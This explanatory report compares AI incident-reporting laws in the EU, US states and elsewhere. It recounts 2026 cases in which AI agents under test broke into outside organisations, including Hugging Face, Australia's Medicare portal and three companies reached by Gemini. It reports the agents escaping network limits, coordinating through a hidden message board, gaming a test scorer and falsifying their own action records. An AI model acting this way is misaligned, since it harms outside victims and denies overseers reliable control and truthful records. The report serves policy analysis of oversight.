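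The words "leads to" rule out near misses. If an engineer stops an AI system just before it shuts down a power grid, no one has to report it. Even a real blackout might not count as a disruption of infrastructure if power returns the next day, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious.

The word "indirectly" widens the definition. For example, if a doctor relies on an AI system's misreading of a scan and the patient dies from the wrong treatment, the system's provider would have to report it because the misreading indirectly led to the death.

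Harm to fundamental rights is the only one of the four harms not qualified by a word like "serious", so a literal reading could cover a hiring system that unlawfully rejects one woman because of her sex. DLA Piper reports that companies have broadly criticised the definition because many of its terms are undefined or vague.

### Has the EU postponed the duty for high-risk systems?

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may file an incomplete report first and add the rest later, according to *EU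 AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide. It must also investigate the incident without altering the system in ways that could spoil the evidence.

The EU AI Act's incident reporting rule, Article 73, has applied since 2 August 2026 under *Article 113*, which sets the Act's start dates. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk AI, but Article 73 is not in the chapter affected. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the first three sections of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

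The reporting duty in Article 73 is formally in force, but in practice the EU has postponed it. The delayed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, and until it applies, it is hard to see whom Article 73 could bind. The amendments also exempt systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly might therefore never fall under Article 73, unless a public authority uses it.

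The amendments also changed who receives some reports. If a lab builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. A start-up that builds the same system on another company's model will report to a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as part of a wider move towards central enforcement.

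The two companies could also face different penalties. The Act's list of violations that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover does not include breaches of Article 73, so each country decides how to punish a provider that fails to report. The new rules let the AI Office impose fines on that scale for any violation by the companies it supervises, including violations not on the list.

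### The duty for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". This requirement took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not fine providers for breaking it until August 2026.

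The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) turns "undue delay" into numbers. A company that has signed it must send a first report within:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves)
- 10 days for a death
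- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This staged reporting is much like DORA's. The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a lab that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report.

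Signing the code is voluntary. Most leading Western labs signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still obey Article 55, but that article sets no fixed deadlines, so the AI Office would have to show that a particular delay was undue. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident from the spring in which its agents took over a German-language wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

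### The Commission's guidance and templates

The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, along with a reporting template (Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025)). The draft gives incident reporting several purposes, including early warning, accountability, corrective measures and transparency (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025)). Other industries have found it hard to use the same reports for both learning and accountability.

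Tech Policy Press's *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for assuming that one system fails once and causes one harm. If thousands of shopping agents reacted to each other's orders and bought up all the stock of a medicine, no single agent would have malfunctioned badly, and each provider could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

Reports under Article 55 have a separate template. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. This should reassure a lab's lawyers somewhat, but it is much weaker than the safe harbour for US pilots, because the AI Office can still investigate the facts in the report.

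### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a critical safety incident as any of the following, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
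- a lab loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York and Illinois use the same categories. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

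Three of the four categories thus require actual harm. Lawmakers amended the bill to meet opponents' objections, limiting some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

As a result, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable in California unless somebody gets hurt. Anyone trying to prevent a disaster would want to know immediately, because the thieves could use the model for years. The law's whistleblower section defines "critical safety incident" more broadly, to include thefts of weights that cause only property damage.

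Only the deception category can cover a near miss, and it applies only when a model deceives its developer, rather than a customer, to get around controls or monitoring. It excludes deception during evaluations designed to provoke it. This is sensible because labs run such tests constantly and would otherwise have to report deception they provoked for safety research.

The lab has the most discretion in deciding whether the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law doesn't specify a baseline for the increase. A lab that already knew its models sometimes deceive could argue that one more case demonstrated nothing new, while a more cautious lab would report the same behaviour. Listed US companies have similar freedom to decide that a cyberattack is immaterial.

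### How the wording sorts five invented events

The table applies the state laws and Article 55 to a lab that has signed the EU code.

| Event | California, New York, Illinois | EU, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights; nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days |
| During ordinary work, a model deceives staff and disables its monitoring; no harm follows | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not |
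| The model does the same in a test designed to provoke it | No | Probably not |
| An agent deletes a company's data, at a cost of $50 million | No, because nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion | Possibly, if the lost data count as property |
| A chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, and the patient dies | Probably not, because a wrong answer is not a loss of control | Probably, as an indirect cause of death |

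The EU definition covers more kinds of harm than the state laws do, but the state laws also cover one kind of dangerous behaviour even if it hasn't caused harm. A lab that operates in both places therefore can't meet both sets of requirements by following only one.

The laws also treat research differently. The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system on the market. But the EU code expects signatories to track serious incidents throughout a model's life, and it is unclear how far a voluntary code can cover work that the Act might not. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that a break-in by OpenAI's models during an internal test in July 2026 was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

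The state laws have no general exemption for a lab's internal work, though New York exempts universities doing academic research. The states' reporting forms include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Large developers must also send each state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If a model evades oversight in a way that doesn't meet the definition of an incident, it might appear in the summary, but only if the lab's own assessment includes it.

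### When the state clocks start

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives them 72 hours from when they learn enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. New York's 72-hour deadline starts from either a reasonable belief or a "determination", according to the insurance publisher IRMI, and the wording leaves unclear which comes first.

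Suppose staff at a lab have good reason to suspect a critical safety incident on 3 March 2027, and an investigation confirms it on 20 March. The Illinois report is due on 6 March. New York's is probably due the same day, though the lab could try to argue for 23 March. California's is due on 18 March if a reasonable belief counts as discovery, or on 4 April if discovery requires confirmation.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers may amend a report as they learn more, but none of the three laws requires them to. An early report that gives the wrong cause could therefore go uncorrected, whereas DORA would require a bank to send a final report on the cause.

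### Confidentiality, penalties and checks

California has set up a secure portal where developers and members of the public can report in confidence, as described in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). In all three states, the reports are exempt from public-records requests, though officials may share them with other parts of government.

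From 1 January 2027, California must produce a yearly summary with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Only a few companies train frontier models, so the state may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep the companies anonymous. The law doesn't require labs to notify people harmed by an incident.

The state can use a lab's incident reports against it even if the public can't see them. California's law doesn't stop the attorney general, who alone can sue for the penalty, from using a report as evidence. In Illinois, labs must send their reports directly to the attorney general, who enforces the law. US aviation separates receiving reports from enforcement.

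The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A lab with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million under the AI Act, but only $1 million for a violation in California. If the lab thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, the Californian fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of not reporting. Lawsuits and lost trust would probably worry the lab more. New York's law originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but amendments in March 2026 cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

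In California and New York, the penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year must report incidents, yet these laws set no fine if it doesn't.

A low fine matters less if a hidden incident is likely to be discovered. California protects employees who handle safety risks if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but lawmakers removed protection for contractors. Illinois also protects whistleblowers. Cooley notes that New York's amendments deleted its whistleblower protections. New York has one of the shortest reporting deadlines, but it has given up one of the better ways to learn that a lab has missed it.

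Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the audits cover the law's section on safety frameworks, not its section on incident reporting. The auditor will check whether the lab follows its own published process for identifying and responding to incidents, but does not have to look for incidents that the lab failed to report.

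New York's new office can make rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it may be able to strengthen the reporting duty without a new law. California officials must review the definitions of a frontier model and developer every year, but the review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Federal law, China and other countries

Cooley noted in March 2026 that the states had acted without federal legislation on frontier AI. At the time, the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Federal duties to report crashes and device failures apply to some AI products, but not to general-purpose models as such.

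All three states would let a lab comply by following a federal standard that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent to its own. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois would accept only a standard that also requires rigorous independent audits.

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023) require providers that discover illegal content to stop it, correct the problem (for instance, by retraining the model) and report it to the authorities. Providers must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. These requirements are broad, but they mostly concern what a model writes and what its users do.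 They don't clearly cover a model that evades its developer's controls without producing illegal content.

China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set shorter deadlines. Most network operators must report an incident within four hours if it is serious enough, for example one that exposes the data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). An AI company would also have to report a break-in of that size.

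South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must also submit the results to the science ministry, which is closer to filing safety documentation than to reporting each incident.

Laws that don't mention AI can also apply. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products sold in the EU have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. This could cover a flaw that hackers use to steal data from an AI application, but it wouldn't cover an application that gives dangerous advice while its security is intact.

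### How little the laws ask of deployers

The EU has the broadest duty for deployers. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must tell the provider when it has reason to think that a high-risk system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting Deployer Guide* explains. The deployer must also inform the authorities. Because a risk is enough, the duty can cover hazards and near misses that a provider would not have to report under Article 73. But Article 26 is in one of the postponed sections, so the duty will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, it will cover only high-risk systems, which leaves out most companies that use a general-purpose agent to write code or answer customers.

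The American state laws require even less of deployers. New York's RAISE Act does not regulate them as a separate class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, and the Californian and Illinois duties also fall on developers. A hospital or bank may use the public reporting channel, but officials only have to review reports from developers and can choose whether to review others.

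Cooley advises deployers that modify the models they use to check whether this makes them developers. In California it rarely should, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. If a lab trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and a bank adapts it with another 10^22, the bank has contributed about 0.003% of the total.

Suppose that in 2027 an AI agent at a Californian hospital evades its controls and changes patients' prescriptions, and one patient dies. If this counts as a loss of control, SB 53 requires the lab that developed the model to report it within 15 days of discovering it. But it is the hospital that discovers it, and SB 53 doesn't require hospitals to tell the lab or the state. Other laws might require a report about the death or the patients' data, but to authorities that may know nothing about the model.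 Canada's drug safety rules, by contrast, require both drug companies and hospitals to report.

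## What did the AI agent break-ins of 2026 show about failures no law clearly covered?

In 2026, AI agents that several labs were training or testing broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations. AI laws probably did not require the labs to report the break-ins, so the victims, the press and the labs determined when the public heard about them.

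| Case | Break-in | Lab knew | Victim heard from lab | Public knew | Time from lab knowing to public knowing of its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI | 1 day |
| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | At least 6 weeks |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Late July | Google gave no date | 18 September | Nearly 2 months |

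### Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own.

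The agents had been taking a test of hacking skill inside OpenAI, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. According to a technical report by OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also misused an account at a second company and an application belonging to a customer of a third. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two researchers to investigate with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

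OpenAI had several earlier opportunities to see what its agents were doing:

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert remained unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
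| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal software server | OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's announcement | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

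OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm twice before the agents reached Hugging Face. The main failure came at the next step, recognising what was happening. Staff dealt with a compromised server, but the people in charge did not realise that agents were working together to get around OpenAI's controls. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

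The activity that OpenAI discovered on 27 June and 5 July harmed nobody outside the company, so it is hard to fit into any current legal definition. If the law had covered agents that break a developer's limits inside its own systems, OpenAI would have had to report the server takeover after discovering it on 5 July, six days before the attack on Hugging Face. An authority could have done little in six days, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done and might have connected it with the observations from May.

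The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found on 20 July, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Because OpenAI had found the credentials, it would probably have contacted Hugging Face even without the public announcement. It is less certain that OpenAI would have told the public within a day.

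The dates on which OpenAI learned of events come from OpenAI itself. METR's investigation does not confirm them, because OpenAI set the period it covered, and the events in May and OpenAI's response were both out of scope. METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

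They also admit that they knew a report could discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any invited investigator would face this conflict. The investigation is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it can't show whether OpenAI should have recognised the problem sooner.

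### Australia learned of its break-in from an email to a public inbox

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government released to parliament in November.

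OpenAI found the break-in only when it reviewed the records of billions of agent runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had found and used to read parts of the server's files. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

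Agency staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

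The announcement came 96 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the break-in and at least 29 more to report it, and the government took the last 13. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a break-in, like the GDPR's 72 hours, would have shortened only the second of these periods. The report would still have been due by 15 August, eight weeks after the break-in.

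OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for choosing this inbox. Researchers who find a flaw in a government website normally write to an address like this one, and OpenAI's email reads much like a researcher's. But researchers usually warn about something an attacker could do, and OpenAI's agent had already done it. An official recipient for such reports would have helped, and Australia's government could name one in the dedicated AI safety legislation it plans for 2027.

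In *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, Hollingworth (2026) reported that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Hollingworth also reported that the agent might have compromised three other government systems. Albanese later said OpenAI had been very constructive and open since the breach became public.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI apologised for its models' unauthorised access and for its own response, and called the breach a new kind of cyber incident. It also accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting until its internal investigation was complete, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*. Staged reporting, which DORA requires of banks, is meant to prevent this kind of delay.

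On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had mishandled the incident (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)). Kwon promised changes including immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. Des Viranna, a consultant quoted there, objected that the commitments had come only when a parliament asked for them. His objection is slightly unfair, since OpenAI had set out changes in its apology a week earlier, but that apology came after the prime minister had publicly announced the breach.

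### Google, Anthropic and the tester they shared

In May, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for several labs. Gemini's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name. In one case the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials it found online. Google says the model stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company.

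Irregular said it had notified all the relevant labs in late July. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* learned of them. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public only when the newspaper asked for comment.

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the company had made sure the three organisations knew and had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing (The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026)). She did not say when they were told. If Google told them in July, the two-month silence did them little harm and mainly kept regulators, other potential victims and the public from learning about the risk. If it told them in September, they had gone two months without a warning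 they could have acted on.

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents linked to Irregular. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and the company later published its own assessment of the incident. Meta said in August that its incident had not involved an escape from a test environment or a sophisticated attack. Google was therefore one of the last major labs to disclose such an incident, though disclosure was less risky by then because its competitors had already admitted to the same kind of failure.

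The failures at the four companies had a common cause in how one firm, Irregular, ran its tests, although they looked separate to a newspaper reader. An authority that received reports from all four labs could have seen the connection quickly. Instead, the labs heard about the problem from Irregular, which had no duty to tell a regulator under the state AI laws because it is not a frontier developer. Responsibility for the tests was also unclear. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side may have relied on precautions it thought the other was taking.

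The least documented case is the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring. By 10 September, Axios had covered it in a story about researchers who search the open web for rogue agents, which suggests that outsiders helped bring it to light. OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission, but the date of the report is not public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed it before or after outsiders began asking questions.

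### Did California's law cover the Hugging Face attack?

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the attack against the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Only California's law was in force at the time. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. That leaves the category for models that deceive their developer, which has several elements:

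| Element | Reasons to think the attack met it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | Agents falsified parts of the records of their own actions | They mostly got in by hacking, which need not involve deceiving anyone at OpenAI |
| It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Agents got around limits on internet access and on contact with each other | They falsified records to fool the test's scorer, which may not count as a control or as monitoring |
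| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company | The test did ask for hacking, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" | There were no injuries, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion |

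Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report partly answered that question a month later. Agents had done extensive research into editing or deleting their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. These findings make the first element easier to meet than Arnold and Llerena could have known.

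The second element is still a problem, because the law requires the deception to serve the subversion. The agents subverted OpenAI's network controls and also falsified records, but the lab could argue that these acts had separate aims. The state could answer that developers use the same records to monitor their agents, so falsifying them subverts monitoring whatever the motive.

Arnold and Llerena consider the last element the hardest to satisfy. They point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases what it could do in a catastrophe, and that the attack was still far from causing mass injury. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the attack as evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". That comes close to admitting that the incident demonstrated something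 new about the risk. But OpenAI published it on 26 August. If California's 15 days ran from 20 July, a report was due on 4 August, before either this statement or METR's findings were public.

This timing illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the definition. A lab, or an official checking on it, may need a long investigation to establish whether a model was deceptive or how much the risk has increased. Incident reports are supposed to produce that information, but under this definition a report is due only once somebody already has it. Even if a report had been mandatory, California would have required little more than the date and a short description.

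The other cases are further from meeting the definition. Gemini stopped when it recognised a real company, which suggests it wasn't trying to deceive Google, and the Medicare agent caused no known injury. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the break-ins has clearly met the definition. California keeps incident reports confidential, so a lab could have filed one voluntarily without the public knowing.

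### Did the EU's law cover it?

Under the EU's definition, a serious incident must lead to one of four harms but need not involve deception. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, and it did not seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, even if a website for sharing AI models counts as critical.

The case for serious harm to property is stronger. Agents copied private code and data, and Hugging Face had to replace credentials and investigate the damage. Whether this was serious harm to property depends on how much the recovery cost and whether copied data count as harmed property.

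The attack may also have breached obligations that protect fundamental rights. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so exposing users' personal data could count as such a breach. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. On this reading, OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on facts that only Hugging Face could establish.

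Lawyers disagree about whether the attack was reportable in the EU. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that it was, and state in their article's subtitle that the incident "was reportable under the EU AI Act". Fischer and Presta consider it unclear. They cite Bastians and Herbosch's article to support the view that the definition arguably excludes the attack, which is the opposite of the article's conclusion about this case.

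Fischer and Presta's doubt has some basis in the Act, which doesn't list cyberattacks among the four harms. The Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. If the voluntary code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied and ran from 20 July, OpenAI's report was due on 25 July.

Some lawyers object more broadly that the Act's exemption for research and testing covers such incidents. This is more convincing for the internal research model that led the attack, which OpenAI never intended to release, than for the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with more safeguards. An attack by an unreleased model alone would be a harder case for the EU. The agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on an internal model.

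OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack despite the legal uncertainty. That uncertainty would matter more if a lab preferred not to report.

### The EU asked for more than the labs had volunteered

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relying on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in October that the office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the recipients, but said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

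On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The investigations would test whether the Act applies to agents that escape during testing. They may not settle whether the labs had to report, because a lab can break the Act's risk-management rules even if it reports every incident on time.

The press has named only OpenAI and Anthropic as targets, and both had disclosed their incidents before any known request from the AI Office. Google, which stayed silent for nearly two months, has not been named. This may be justified, since Gemini's break-ins seem to have been less serious than the attack on Hugging Face and came to light later. But a lab's lawyer could reasonably conclude that early disclosure brings investigators sooner. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that, while reporting remained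 voluntary, companies that offered information would face more scrutiny than those that did not.

The AI Office can hardly ignore an attack just because the attacker admitted it, but it could lower the fine if the attacker disclosed the attack promptly and raise it if the attacker stayed silent for a long time.

### What can the known cases tell us about the others?

The disclosed break-ins show that a lab can miss a break-in for weeks. OpenAI found the Medicare case by searching old records, so a lab that kept poorer records or never searched them would have had nothing to disclose. Victims can miss break-ins too. Hugging Face, a technology company, detected its intruder within days, while Services Australia appears to have learned of its intruder from OpenAI's email 83 days later.

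Every case involved outsiders, as victims, testers or both, and any of them could have made it public. When an agent breaks its limits entirely within a lab's systems, no outsider may know. The public knows that agents took over one of OpenAI's servers in late June mainly because the attack on Hugging Face followed. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' intentions across the major AI companies. These include cheating on tasks as well as escapes, so they are not a count of hidden break-ins, but most never became separate news stories.

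The known cases could be nearly all of the break-ins by the labs' agents or a small fraction of them. The number of known cases per lab also doesn't show how safe each lab is. OpenAI has the most, which could mean that its agents are harder to control, that it runs more of them, or that it searched its records more thoroughly than its competitors.

It is also unclear whether labs would disclose their worst incidents. Listed companies tended to hide severe cyberattacks and admit mild ones. OpenAI quickly admitted to a severe attack in July, but Hugging Face had already announced it and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. The Medicare case is a better test because OpenAI could probably have stayed silent. It did report that break-in, but it took at least 29 days and sent the report to the wrong inbox.

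## How many AI failures go unreported, and how could anyone know?

The break-ins by labs' agents became known because victims noticed them, testers knew about them or a lab searched its old records. Most organisations use AI for more ordinary work, such as answering customers, summarising documents and sorting job applications. When AI fails at this work, the organisations often have no duty to tell anyone, so researchers rely mainly on news reports.

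### The public collections

The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, lists harms and near harms from AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review submissions before publishing them. AIAAIC works similarly but also accepts controversies about AI. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* relies on software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so it isn't a separate source of incidents.

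In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and AIAAIC held 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). By mid-November 2026 the AI Incident Database's entry numbers had reached 1,828. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reported 148 new entries from May to July 2026, compared with 108 in the roundup for the three months to January. The OECD's monitor is much larger, with about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, up from the 14,530 reported in April by *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

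The OECD total is a poor count of failures because it includes entries such as a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, then removed duplicates and OECD entries without actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026.

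Growth in these collections doesn't show that AI is failing more often, because more people use AI, more journalists write about it and editors search more widely. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Journalists' interest also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds that some themes are getting a smaller share of coverage, while others come and go.

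The press also draws on the databases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a post on the AI Incident Database's blog that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### What the news leaves out

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions within ten days, which gives researchers a rare second count to compare with incident databases. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars from January 2019 to February 2025. The database, which covers the whole world, recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the companies reported up to 22 collisions a month in California alone. The two monthly counts were also barely correlated (0.123), so months with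 more collisions did not reliably have more database entries. One of the researchers works for the organisation that runs the database and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its gaps.

Some of the difference is deliberate, since a scraped bumper may not belong in a database of AI harms. But nobody could have worked out from the press-based list alone how often the cars crashed or whether crashes were becoming more common.

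Language also affects which incidents get recorded. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. As a result, about 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Similar searches in other small countries would probably find many more incidents that the international press ignored.

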